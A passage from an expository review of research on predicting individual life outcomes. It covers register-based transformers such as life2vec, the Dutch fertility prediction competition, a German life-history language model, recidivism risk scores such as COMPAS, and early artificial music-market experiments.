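The sample includes children whose grades were close to the forecast, but the paper presents individual cases and doesn't compare how often these children and the others experienced disruptive events, such as losing a parent or moving house. If such events were equally common in both groups, they would explain much less than the stories suggest. Another test would be to remove every mention of grades from the transcripts and ask readers who don't know the results to make a forecast. If the readers couldn't beat the algorithm, the interviews would have supplied explanations but no predictive information.

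The interviews did not reveal any small set of extra variables that would have greatly improved the forecasts. This finding is less vulnerable to the criticism above. Hindsight makes patterns easier to find, so failing to find a common one is more informative than finding 40 separate stories. The finding doesn't rule out causes that families couldn't have described, such as genetic differences.

### How large the effects of luck are

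Some researchers treat the variance their models can't explain as an indirect sign of good and bad luck, as in *Unequal Luck*, a preprint on education. *Equal Opportunity and Luck* notes that this method also counts omitted variables and mistakes in the model as luck. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm had an R² of 0.013 and predicted lifespans of 76 to 82 years for most people. The predictors were basic social and demographic facts, and a doctor with a patient's medical file would presumably do better, so the low R² isn't good evidence that lifespan is almost 99% luck.

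A more direct approach is to study events that happen to people more or less at random. In *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026) combine this research with theories of luck and studies of failed prediction. They describe unexpected events as a likely reason that lives are hard to predict, and count thousands of published estimates of how random events affect people's later lives. Such estimates avoid most of the hindsight problem. In Bella's case, this approach would mean comparing many children whose fathers died, including those who went on to do well, with similar children whose fathers lived.

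Estimates of how much life events affect happiness vary a great deal. *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors, personality, health behaviours, cognition* summarises earlier work in which even a lottery win or paralysis seemed to make a fairly small difference. A later meta-analysis found that some events, such as unemployment, could have lasting effects, and that people reacted to the same event very differently, so knowing that an event will happen is not enough to predict how it will affect someone.

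An event can also transform a life without mattering much to overall accuracy. If it affects a share *p* of people and shifts their outcome by *d* standard deviations, it accounts for *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² of the variance. An event that affects 2% of children and lowers their grades by a full standard deviation accounts for about 2%. The best Challenge forecast left 81% of the variance in grades unexplained, so it would take about 40 such events, all independent, to explain the rest. If each lowered grades by only 0.3 standard deviations, it would take about 460.

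A few dramatic events like the death of Bella's father are therefore unlikely to explain most of the error. Research on twins supports this. *Nonshared environment*, a paper on why siblings differ, cites interviews with pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered major depression. The researchers were surprised that only one pair blamed a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence. Depression is not the same as school grades, and the twins gave their accounts in hindsight, which can make a single event seem decisive, but most pairs did not describe one.

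Small events could matter more if their effects grow. In *Luck and Success in Millions of Life Courses*, van de Rijt (2025) asks whether lucky people pull further ahead of unlucky ones over time. He compares the later incomes of people who had led similar lives until one of them had good or bad luck, using surveys of thousands of Americans and register data on millions of Swedes. If the income gap closes, missing most lucky breaks would matter little to a forecaster, but if it widens, a break too minor for any survey to record could leave two similar people with very different incomes decades later.

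## Predicting lives from population registers and language models

The survey competitions left open whether forecasts of people's lives were poor because researchers had too few families to learn from or because they used older methods. Researchers in Denmark and the Netherlands have since used government registers, which cover a whole population. Some also used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, which learns how the items in a sequence (usually words) relate to one another.

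### Danish lives as sequences

In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a transformer called life2vec on Danish labour and health records from 2008 to 2015. The labour records list each taxable payment a person received, such as a salary or pension, with the job, industry, municipality and working hours. The health records list hospital visits and diagnoses.

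The researchers turned each record into a short "sentence" of codes. For example, a payment to a bank manager in the town of Køge becomes four codes, for banking, Køge, manager and one of 100 income levels. They added the person's age and the date to each sentence, then joined the sentences in order into one sequence covering eight years of the person's life.

An earlier preprint by Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), also titled *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, describes two stages of training. In the first, the researchers hid or altered some of the codes and trained the model to recover the originals. They also swapped events within some sequences and trained the model to detect the swaps. Neither task requires knowing what happened to anyone later. By the end of this stage, the model had arranged the 100 income levels in the right order, although it had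 started with only arbitrary labels for them. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to predict a particular outcome.

Their main outcome was whether a person would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They limited this task to people aged 35 to 65, because deaths are rare among younger people and common among older ones, and tested the model on 100,000 people. They compared it with several simpler models:

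- a life table, which used only age and sex
- a logistic regression and a basic neural network, which used counts of how often each code appeared
- a recurrent neural network, an older kind of sequence model, which used the same sequences as life2vec

The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between the yes-or-no forecasts and the actual outcomes, adjusted for people who had emigrated or disappeared. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines. Its accuracy rose with each kind of record the researchers added, and details about employers made a large difference. This suggests that missing facts had limited the predictions made from fewer records.

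Life2vec's advantage was less consistent for personality. Savcisens and colleagues also predicted people's answers to ten questions about extraversion, and life2vec was significantly better than the recurrent network on only four of them. On another question, the recurrent network did better than chance and life2vec did not.

The researchers also looked at deaths among people whom the model had placed at very low risk. Two of the five deaths they describe were accidents, and the other three were from brain cancer, cervical cancer and a heart attack. Probably nothing could have predicted the accidents years in advance. A scan or a blood test might have given some warning of the other deaths, but the registers had no such results for people who had not been to hospital.

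### The 78.8% accuracy figure

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with those of the Fragile Families Challenge and conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible with highly detailed data. News reports said that life2vec could predict death with 78.8% accuracy. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), the research group behind the model, published a Q&A to correct misunderstandings of this number.

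More than 95% of the people in the study survived the four years, so a forecaster could have been right that often by always predicting survival. To remove this advantage, the researchers calculated accuracy as if half the people had died and half had survived. On this measure, random guessing would score 50%, and life2vec scored 78.8%.

This figure can't be compared with the Challenge's R² scores, or even converted into an R². Suppose that 3% of people die and that two models both have an accuracy of 78.8% on the balanced sample.

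| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths correctly predicted | 78.8% | 60% |
| Survivors correctly predicted | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy on the balanced sample | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Share of people predicted to die who do die | 10% | 44% |
| R² in the real population | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The R² values assume that the forecaster replaces each "yes" or "no" with the true death rate for that group. Model A's forecasts would have an R² of 0.33 if half the people had died, but only 0.05 at the real death rate, about what the Challenge teams achieved for job loss. Model B's R² is almost five times as high as Model A's, although their headline accuracy is identical.

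In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Salganik says it is hard to tell exactly how well life2vec does relative to reality, even though Savcisens and colleagues found it significantly better than guessing that everyone survives. Michael Ludkovski, a statistician who works on insurance risk, points out that actuaries give each person a risk score rather than simply predicting whether they will die.

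Most mortality studies pool people of different ages and predict who will die within a few years, so age accounts for most of their predictive power, as Breen and Seltzer explain in *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* Savcisens and colleagues partly addressed this by including the life table among their baselines, but the 78.8% still includes whatever age contributed.

Breen and Seltzer removed the effect of age by following about 121,000 American men, all born in 1910. Their predictions of lifespan, described in an earlier section, had an R² of 0.013. The predictors came from the 1940 census, when the men were 29 or 30, and the deaths occurred between ages 65 and 95. Among men who reached 65, those with a college education lived nearly three years longer on average than those with only elementary schooling. But within each group, the ages at death were spread over more than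 25 years, so knowing a man's education helped little in predicting when he would die.

Better knowledge of risk might not help much with this task. Breen and Seltzer cite a 1988 calculation in which the demographer Vaupel assumed that children inherit their frailty (underlying risk of death) entirely from their parents. Even then, frailty would explain only 2% to 5% of the variance in lifespan, because two people with the same risk of dying each year can still die decades apart.

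### The Dutch births competition

Life2vec and the Challenge differed in country, outcome, time span and measure, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of larger data. The PreFer competition (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) came closer by setting the same task for a survey and a population register. It asked researchers to use data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

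In the survey phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams made 69 valid submissions. They had more than 30,000 variables on health, work, relationships, values and plans, but the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 people. The teams trained their models on 987 of these people, and the organisers kept the other 395 as holdout data.

In the register phase, 12 teams made 11 valid submissions. The registers covered almost 6 million people, of whom about 4 million were in the training data and more than 1 million in the final holdout set. Many of the records went back to the 1990s. The records included each person's income, wealth, job, education, address and household, and identified their relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out data on medical treatments and prescriptions because that data was too sensitive.

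Sivak and colleagues compared the submissions with two simple regressions. The demographic baseline used age, sex, education, partnership status and existing children. The intentions baseline, possible only with the survey data, used people's answers about whether and when they hoped to have a child.

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers: demographic baseline | 49% | 12% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
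| Registers: best submission | 55% | 64% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Survey: demographic baseline | 39% | 18% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Survey: intentions baseline | 76% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Survey: best submission | 91% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The best submissions had F1 scores about three times as high as the demographic baselines, but this exaggerates the improvement. The baselines predicted a birth only when its probability was above 50%, which was rare, so they missed most births. Several teams instead chose the threshold that gave the highest F1. R², which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose from 0.15 to 0.35 in the registers.

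The register and survey scores also come from groups with different birth rates. In the registers, 15% of people had a new child, compared with 22% in the survey. The gap arose because births were overrepresented among the survey's known outcomes. The organisers knew the outcome for people who reported a birth before dropping out, but usually not for people who dropped out without reporting one. F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common, because false alarms then make up a smaller share of the "yes" forecasts.

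To adjust for this, Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes and retrained the best survey model on data with a 15% birth rate, which lowered its F1 score to 0.68. When they also removed births at random from the holdout set to match the register rate, the score fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). That interval includes the register score of 0.59, so most of the survey's apparent lead came from the difference in birth rates.

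They also scored both models on the same people, the survey's holdout group. The mean squared error was 0.12 for the register model and 0.09 for the survey model, a statistically significant difference. The register model was at a slight disadvantage because the team had trained it on the whole population, and survey members may differ a little from everyone else. Even so, having thousands of times as many cases didn't make the register model predict more accurately than the survey model.

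### The value of asking about plans

Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people what they planned to do. Only 38% of the survey submissions beat the intentions baseline, which used a single variable. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning survey model without intentions data, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The F1 of another team's model, which used all the recent survey variables, fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so the thousands of other answers didn't make up for the loss.

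Salganik doubted that one extra variable could have transformed the predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge. For births, one variable does make a very large difference, and demographers already knew to ask about it. People know things about their own future that tax records don't contain. It is harder to think of an equivalent question for a nine-year-old's grades six years later, or for an eviction that the family doesn't expect.

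Part of the variable's power comes simply from one of its categories, which was for people who were already pregnant or whose partner was. Predicting a birth is easy when the pregnancy is already known, and the registers, which lacked medical data, had no direct record of pregnancies.

Births soon after the cut-off were also the easiest to predict from the registers. The best model's recall fell over the three years, most steeply in the first months of 2021. An error in the data may explain a small part of this. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, partly relies on later births to work out which unmarried people were living together, so a few of the 2020 records contained information about later births. When Sivak and colleagues removed the births this could have affected, the best score dropped only from 0.59 to 0.58.

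### Larger samples and newer methods

Accuracy gains shrank as Sivak and colleagues added cases, which suggests that sample size was not the main problem. They retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 with all 4 million cases, but gains were marginal after about 100,000. The best survey model improved little after about 1,000 cases, although the researchers could test it only up to 1,688.

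These results suggest that a larger sample would have improved the Challenge teams' scores only modestly. However, the register curve describes only one model, built from decision trees with about 100 hand-picked variables. A more flexible model might improve more with millions of cases.

Another experiment provides tentative evidence that very large samples contain extra predictive information. Sivak and colleagues used the forecasts of register models as inputs to the survey model, which scored 0.63 without them. Forecasts from register models trained on up to 500,000 people, using only variables that the survey also had, did not improve the score. Training on the full 4 million people raised it to 0.65, and adding the variables found only in the registers raised it to 0.68. The holdout set had fewer than 400 people, so gains this small may be noise.

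The newer methods did not win either phase. One team trained a transformer similar to life2vec on about 19 million life sequences, then on the births task. It reached an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the winning team's decision trees, which used default settings. This tests the approach more directly than the original life2vec study did, because independent teams competed on the same task.

Another team also scored 0.57, using the language model Llama 3.1. The version it used had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, when the competition took place. The team rewrote each person's records as a "book of life", a plain-language biography of about three pages, and trained the model to predict births from it. But each book also contained a forecast from a decision-tree model, and the team attributes most of the score to that forecast. Without it, the language model did worse in the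 team's own tests. The score is therefore weak evidence that language models can predict births from life histories.

Scarce computing power limited both approaches. The teams had to work on a secure supercomputer with restricted time, so the language-model team kept its biographies short. These methods had no advantage in the competition under those conditions, but a much larger language model with full access to the records could do better.

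As in the Challenge, combining the best submissions did not improve on the winner in either phase. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm was not the main obstacle, but acknowledge that more computing power and data could change this.

### A simulated ceiling for births

Births offer an unusual chance to estimate how much of the error is due to luck, because medical researchers have measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail. Sivak and colleagues used these figures to simulate a population in which they controlled every cause of a birth:

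1. They drew women at random from 1,231 survey members, keeping each woman's age, whether she had a partner, and whether she wanted a child within three years.
2. Each woman who had a partner and wanted a child started trying at once. The simulation gave her a random monthly chance of conceiving and a random age at which she would become infertile. It then decided by chance when she conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth.
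3. Women without a partner had no children. Women with a partner who didn't want a child had none either, except for a few who became pregnant at random because contraception failed.
4. The researchers fitted a simple regression to part of this population, using only age, partnership and intentions, and scored its predictions on the rest.

Nothing else affected births in the simulation, so the remaining errors came from the randomness the researchers had built in. They treat the resulting F1 score as an upper limit on prediction.

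The ceiling depends mainly on the share of births that result from failed contraception. If that share is 1%, the ceiling is 0.96 for the registers and 0.94 for the survey. If it is 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings fall to 0.88 and 0.86. No forecaster in the simulation can predict these births, so the best recall in the survey version falls to 83%.

The ceiling is high, despite the uncertainty of conception, because the window is three years long. A woman with a 20% chance of conceiving each month has about 27 months to conceive and still give birth in time, so her chance of failing is only about 0.2%. In a one-year window she would have about three months, and her chance of success would be roughly 49%. Luck still matters over three years for less fertile women, since about a quarter of those with a 5% monthly chance would not conceive in time. These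 figures leave out miscarriages, but they show why the role of luck in an outcome depends on the time span.

The real ceiling could be lower than the simulated one, because the simulation leaves out many kinds of chance events. Its couples never break up, delay or change their minds, and its single women never meet someone and have a child. In the survey, 12 of the 337 women who had a partner and expected no more children had a child within three years. Losing a job or falling ill can also change people's plans. For these reasons, Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the role of chance.

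The ceiling could also be too low, because some of what the simulation treats as chance may have measurable causes. Genes and exposure to pollution may affect fertility and miscarriage, and unplanned births are more common in some groups than others. Sivak and colleagues accept that part of this uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, but argue that much of it cannot be reduced in practice, because predicting a conception would require data on individual cells and menstrual cycles. Yan and Rahal's objection that nobody can know the true ceiling therefore still stands.

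For the survey, the gap between the best model and the simulated ceiling was entirely in recall. The model's precision of 91% matched the simulated model's, so its "yes" forecasts were about as reliable as the simulation allows. But its recall was 66%, compared with 83% to 99% in the simulation, which means it missed about a third of births. Some of those parents may have changed their minds or found a partner after 2020, and no question asked that year could have fully captured such changes.

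The simulated ceiling assumes that the forecaster knows everyone's intentions, which the registers don't record, so the best score that any method could reach with the registers alone may be well below 0.88. The gap for the registers, from 0.59 to 0.88 or 0.96, includes the effects of missing facts, imperfect models and kinds of chance that the simulation left out. The study can't separate these effects, so the gap doesn't measure how much a better algorithm could gain.

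### A language model trained on German life histories

The strongest result so far for a language model uses data from a decades-long German household survey. In *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people as dated events, such as finishing school, changing jobs, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They trained an existing language model with 24 billion parameters on these histories. The model had already learned from ordinary text, for example, how apprenticeships relate to vocational certificates, so it didn't have to learn this from the survey.

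In the main test, the researchers cut off each person's history at a random point and had the models predict the next event. LifeSentence predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the next-best model, which used decision trees. The gap widened to 35.3% against 15.0% when the forecast also had to give the right age. Liu and colleagues call this a threefold improvement in their abstract, but their figures show a little more than a doubling.

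A transformer trained only on the survey predicted 50.4% of event types correctly, worse than a logistic regression at 52.9%. Knowledge from text therefore seems to have made up for the survey's small sample, which would be a way to reduce learning error without surveying more families.

However, predicting the next event is easier in some respects than predicting how someone will be doing six years later. The forecaster knows that something will happen next, and some events follow almost automatically from earlier ones, as the end of military service follows its start. Forecasts over longer periods were less precise. When the task was to predict the timing of a named future event, the average error was 4.23 years. Liu and colleagues also chose and trained the competing models themselves, so the results lack the safeguards of the common task method.

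### Comparisons on the same task

None of these studies exceeded the limit on prediction suggested by the Fragile Families Challenge, because none predicted the Challenge's outcomes. The R² of 0.53 for Dutch births is far above the 0.2 for American children's grades, but births are a different outcome, many of the parents had planned them, and some pregnancies had already begun. Cantrell and colleagues did return to five of the Challenge's outcomes, but they used the same survey and standard methods.

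In PreFer, where everyone had the same task, changing the information affected accuracy more than changing the algorithm. The life2vec-style transformer did no better than decision trees on the same registers. Including a question about people's plans raised accuracy far more than adding millions of cases.

Researchers could test the newer models directly by giving the Challenge's data to a system like LifeSentence and scoring its predictions for the original holdout families. For births, Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating PreFer as the registers grow, to measure whether new methods improve predictions of the same outcome.

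## Simple and complex models of reoffending

Criminologists have forecast reoffending, or recidivism, since the 1920s. Because courts act on these forecasts, researchers have tested them many times. In several tests, a formula that used a few facts about each person predicted about as well as a more complex model. This may be because reoffending depends so heavily on chance that no model can do much better, or because the complex models had little useful information.

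### Risk scores and arrests

A risk score is a number for how likely a person is to reoffend. One of the best-known scoring tools in the United States is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), owned by equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS works. Defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software then gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, where 1–4 is "low", 5–7 "medium" and 8–10 "high". By 2018, courts had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

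Judges use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial and how long their sentences should be, and parole boards use the scores when considering early release. *Algorithmic fairness* explains that a high score can keep someone from getting a lighter sentence or early release.

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but researchers usually test risk scores against arrests, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. Arrest records omit offenders the police never catch and include some people who did nothing wrong. *Fairness Deconstructed* (Movva, 2021) argues that much of the research on fair algorithms neglects such problems with crime data.

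Researchers often measure the accuracy of risk scores with AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* describes 0.70 as the increasingly accepted standard for well-designed tools. At 0.70, the non-reoffender has the higher score in about three in ten such pairs. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a tool can do well on it even if all its stated probabilities are too high.

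### Online participants and a two-variable formula

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people recruited online. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica had used to investigate racial bias in COMPAS. They wrote a short description of each defendant, giving age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and Dressel and Farid took the majority answer as the group's prediction.

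They also fitted two logistic regressions. One used the same seven facts the participants saw, and the other only age and the number of prior convictions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019) reports that the two-variable model performed almost identically to COMPAS.

| Forecaster | Facts about each defendant | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| "No" for everyone | None | 52% |
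| Average participant | 7 | 62% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 7 | 67% |
| COMPAS | 137, or 6 according to equivant | 65% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 67% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | About the same as COMPAS |

Dressel said that the results, along with earlier work on fairness, cast significant doubt on "the entire effort of predicting recidivism."

equivant replied that COMPAS calculates its risk score from only six inputs, and that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs instead. If that is correct, the contest was between two inputs and six, and it shows little about what a truly complex model could do.

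The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested the two-variable model on the same data they used to build it, which would have inflated its accuracy. But a model with two variables, fitted to thousands of defendants, can overfit only slightly. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) later trained a similar simple regression on the other 6,214 defendants, and it predicted correctly for 68% of the original 1,000.

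The simple models had a different advantage because the researchers had fitted them to defendants from Broward County. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites research in which simple models, some short enough to fit on a page, matched the accuracy of complex ones and beat COMPAS on data from Florida and Kentucky. The same research found that models of reoffending transferred poorly between jurisdictions. A tool designed for many places could therefore predict less accurately than a local formula, even if the tool used better information.

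### Feedback, base rates and extra information

Critics of Dressel and Farid objected that the participants had more help than a judge would. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the descriptions contained almost only good predictors of reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick these out from a lot of other information. Judges also rarely learn what happened to the people they released.

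Lin and colleagues tested how much such conditions mattered. They chose four datasets in which the share of people who reoffended ranged from 9% to 48%, and collected 32,250 forecasts from 645 participants. They told only some participants whether their answers were right. In two datasets, some participants also saw ten more risk factors, including employment, education and substance use.

With feedback and the original Broward data, participants were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate, much the same as before. People did worse than the models when reoffending was rare. Only 11% of the Broward defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, and COMPAS and a logistic regression each predicted correctly for 89% of all defendants. Participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it, because they predicted far too many arrests even though the researchers had told them the true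 rate.

A forecaster who said "no" every time would also have scored 89%, the same as the algorithms. Lin and colleagues therefore looked at rankings too, and found from them that the ten additional facts were useful. In a group of 1,954 people on probation, they measured the share of those who later returned to prison who had been in the half ranked riskiest. With the additional facts, this share was 58% for participants, 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for a logistic regression fitted to these data. A random ranking would have scored 50%.

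The additional facts improved the regression's AUC but had almost no effect on its percentage of correct yes-or-no forecasts. Hardly anyone had a risk above 50%, so the best forecast was still "no" for nearly everyone. Dressel and Farid's main comparison counted only correct answers. Such a comparison can therefore show a tie between two models even if one is considerably better at distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

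Yes-or-no scoring also ignores calibration. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the Broward data and treated the share of participants who predicted reoffending as a probability. These probabilities were too extreme. A logistic regression was better calibrated, and a more complex model made of decision trees, using the same seven facts, was slightly better still.

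### The National Institute of Justice challenge

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Department of Justice, applied the common task method to reoffending. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition. Entrants received data on more than 25,000 people released on parole in Georgia, including their criminal histories, prison records and conditions of supervision. They had to estimate the probability of arrest for each person in the holdout data in the first, second and third years after release. The agency scored between 54 and 57 entries for each year.

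White and colleagues compared the winners with simple benchmarks that gave everyone the average arrest rate for their sex, race or age group, or a combination of these. The table shows the Brier scores for men, who made up most of the sample. The last column is the winner's R², calculated from its Brier score and the score of a model that gives every man the same risk.

| Year after release | Arrested | Same risk for every man | Best demographic benchmark | Best winning entry | R² of winner |
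|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 0.11 |

The winners clearly beat the benchmarks, but most of the squared error remained. The first year gives the fairest test, because for the second and third years entrants also had data such as programme attendance and reports of delinquency, averaged over all three years of supervision. A forecast for the second year could therefore draw on events during or after that year, which may partly explain the higher R².

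The benchmarks also did not include criminal record, so the competition did not test whether the winners could beat a formula based on age and prior arrests. The National Institute of Justice attributes the winners' lead to both better techniques and additional data, but the published comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025), by one of the winning teams, provides some evidence that technique mattered less than data. The team used a complex model built from decision trees, but reports that many different models predicted about equally well.

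### Noise or redundant information

Simple and complex models could perform equally well because the outcome is noisy. Whether the police arrest someone may depend on a chance meeting, an argument or a passing patrol car, and no model can find a pattern in such events. Another possible reason is that the complex models' extra variables are redundant. Unemployment or a drug problem may raise a person's risk of arrest, but if either has already led to several arrests, a model that counts prior arrests has captured much of its effect.

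Simple formulas have a long record of success in other fields too. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with the judgement of clinicians. Lin and colleagues cite a later analysis of 41 studies, which found that statistical methods were reliably better than people across a range of outcomes. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the weights in a linear formula often matter little, and that adding up the right variables with equal weights can work well. For example, if two predictors are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale, a score that counts one twice as heavily as the other has a correlation of 0.95 with a score that counts them equally. The two scores rank people in nearly the same order, so they will be about equally accurate.

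Semenova, Rudin and Parr offer a more general explanation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They study the "Rashomon set", which contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one. Under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set includes some simple models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) illustrates the idea with curves. If a complicated curve and all the curves close to it fit the data well, one of the nearby curves is likely to be smoother and simpler.

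Noise tends to make the set of good models larger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes this partly to analysts' choices. Complicated models overfit noisy data, so analysts turn to simpler types of model, and a larger share of these are good.

When an outcome is noisy, a model can also be noticeably wrong about everyone's risk and still score almost as well as the best model. Suppose a simple model's estimate of each person's risk is wrong by five percentage points. By the formula for squared error given earlier, this adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to its Brier score. If the lowest possible score is 0.19, the simple model would score 0.1925, just over 1% worse. The gap between the top entry and the fourth-placed small team in the first year of the Georgia challenge was about this size (0.190 and 0.192 for men).

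Similarly accurate methods can also give different predictions for the same person. COMPAS and the majority vote of Dressel and Farid's participants were about equally accurate, but their predictions matched for only 69% of the defendants. A defendant's forecast could therefore depend on which method the court used.

According to the argument about Rashomon sets, noise makes simple, accurate models more likely to exist, but finding one does not prove that the outcome is noisy. If arrests depended entirely on age, a formula with one variable would predict them perfectly. The models in Broward County also used much the same few facts about each defendant. We therefore can't tell from their similar accuracy whether their errors came from luck or missing information, and the same is true of the agreement among the Fragile Families teams.

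### Richer records and newer models

Some studies have found large gains from adding information. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* followed 679 young people, 43% of whom had a police record of offending within 18 months. A model that used only the number of offences in the previous year had an AUC of 0.67. A logistic regression with more variables reached 0.82, and a more sophisticated regression did no better. In this group, the added variables improved prediction, and a simple model was enough to use them. The one-variable model did not include age, however, so the gain over a formula with both age and record may be smaller.

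Evidence about less common predictors, such as brain scans, is much weaker. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* describes a study in which adding brain scans to clinical risk factors raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. But the study had only 44 patients, so the improvement amounted to about eight more correct predictions.

Complex algorithms have sometimes beaten simple ones on the same data. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reports an AUC of 0.87 for the best model, which combined many decision trees, and 0.82 for logistic regression. Part of that gap may reflect how carefully the researchers tuned the simpler models, because a second type of regression scored 0.75 when it should be able to match logistic regression if well tuned.

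*Man and machine* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. It suggests that machine learning improves predictions only when the data contain non-linear patterns, and that the largest gains come with text, audio or video. Most studies of reoffending have instead used short tables of facts about each person, which may contain few such patterns. A tie between simple and complex models in those studies therefore doesn't show how well a newer model would do with, for example, the full text of case files.

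Predictions can also be much better for some people than for others. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model built for a team that could contact 100 people a month. Of the 100 people it ranked riskiest in the last year of testing, 82 were booked into jail within a year. The rate was 46% for the riskiest 5% as a whole and 2% for the least risky 5%. An average score for everyone would not show how reliable the forecasts were at the extremes.

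### Errors in the recorded outcome

Even someone who could predict crime perfectly would make mistakes when predicting arrests. Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and half of them commit another crime within two years. The police arrest 60% of those who do and, by mistake, 5% of those who don't.

| | Arrested | Not arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Committed a new crime | 300 | 200 |
| Did not commit a new crime | 25 | 475 |

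A forecaster who knew who would commit a crime would predict an arrest for each of the 500 offenders and for nobody else. These forecasts would match the arrest records for 775 of the 1,000 people, a measured accuracy of 77.5%. The AUC would be 0.81 (counting tied pairs as half right) and the R² only 0.34. A researcher who saw these scores might conclude that people's behaviour is hard to predict, even though the forecaster had predicted everyone's behaviour correctly.

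Errors in arrest records can also make behaviour look more predictable than it is. Suppose half the offenders live in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where the police arrest 90% of them, and the other half live where the police arrest only 30%. The totals in the table stay the same. A forecaster who also knew where people lived would predict arrests only for offenders in the heavily policed neighbourhoods, and would be right about 875 people. Accuracy would rise by ten percentage points because the forecaster had learned where the police make arrests, without understanding any better who commits crimes.

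Real arrest records probably contain errors of this kind. Dressel and Farid note that Black people in the United States are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Some of COMPAS's 65% accuracy in Broward County may therefore come from predicting what the police would do, and the arrest data alone cannot show how much.

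## Experiments in which the same songs compete in separate markets

Nobody can rerun the life of a released prisoner or a schoolchild to see whether it would turn out the same way. Hit songs and books raise the same problem. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. They may have overlooked a book that was bound to succeed, or the book may have been lucky. Sales figures can't show which, because they record only what happened once. Matthew Salganik, who later led the Fragile Families Challenge, and two colleagues found a way to run a small market several times.

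### The music market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors chose a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. The 14,341 participants came mostly from another website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

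The researchers assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. A fifth went into the independent condition, where the menu showed only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where the menu also showed how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, and visitors didn't know the other worlds existed.

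In the first experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, 7,192 people saw a single list. In the eight worlds, the most downloaded song was at the top of this list, which made popularity much harder to ignore. Each world had about 700 people, and each independent condition had about 1,400.

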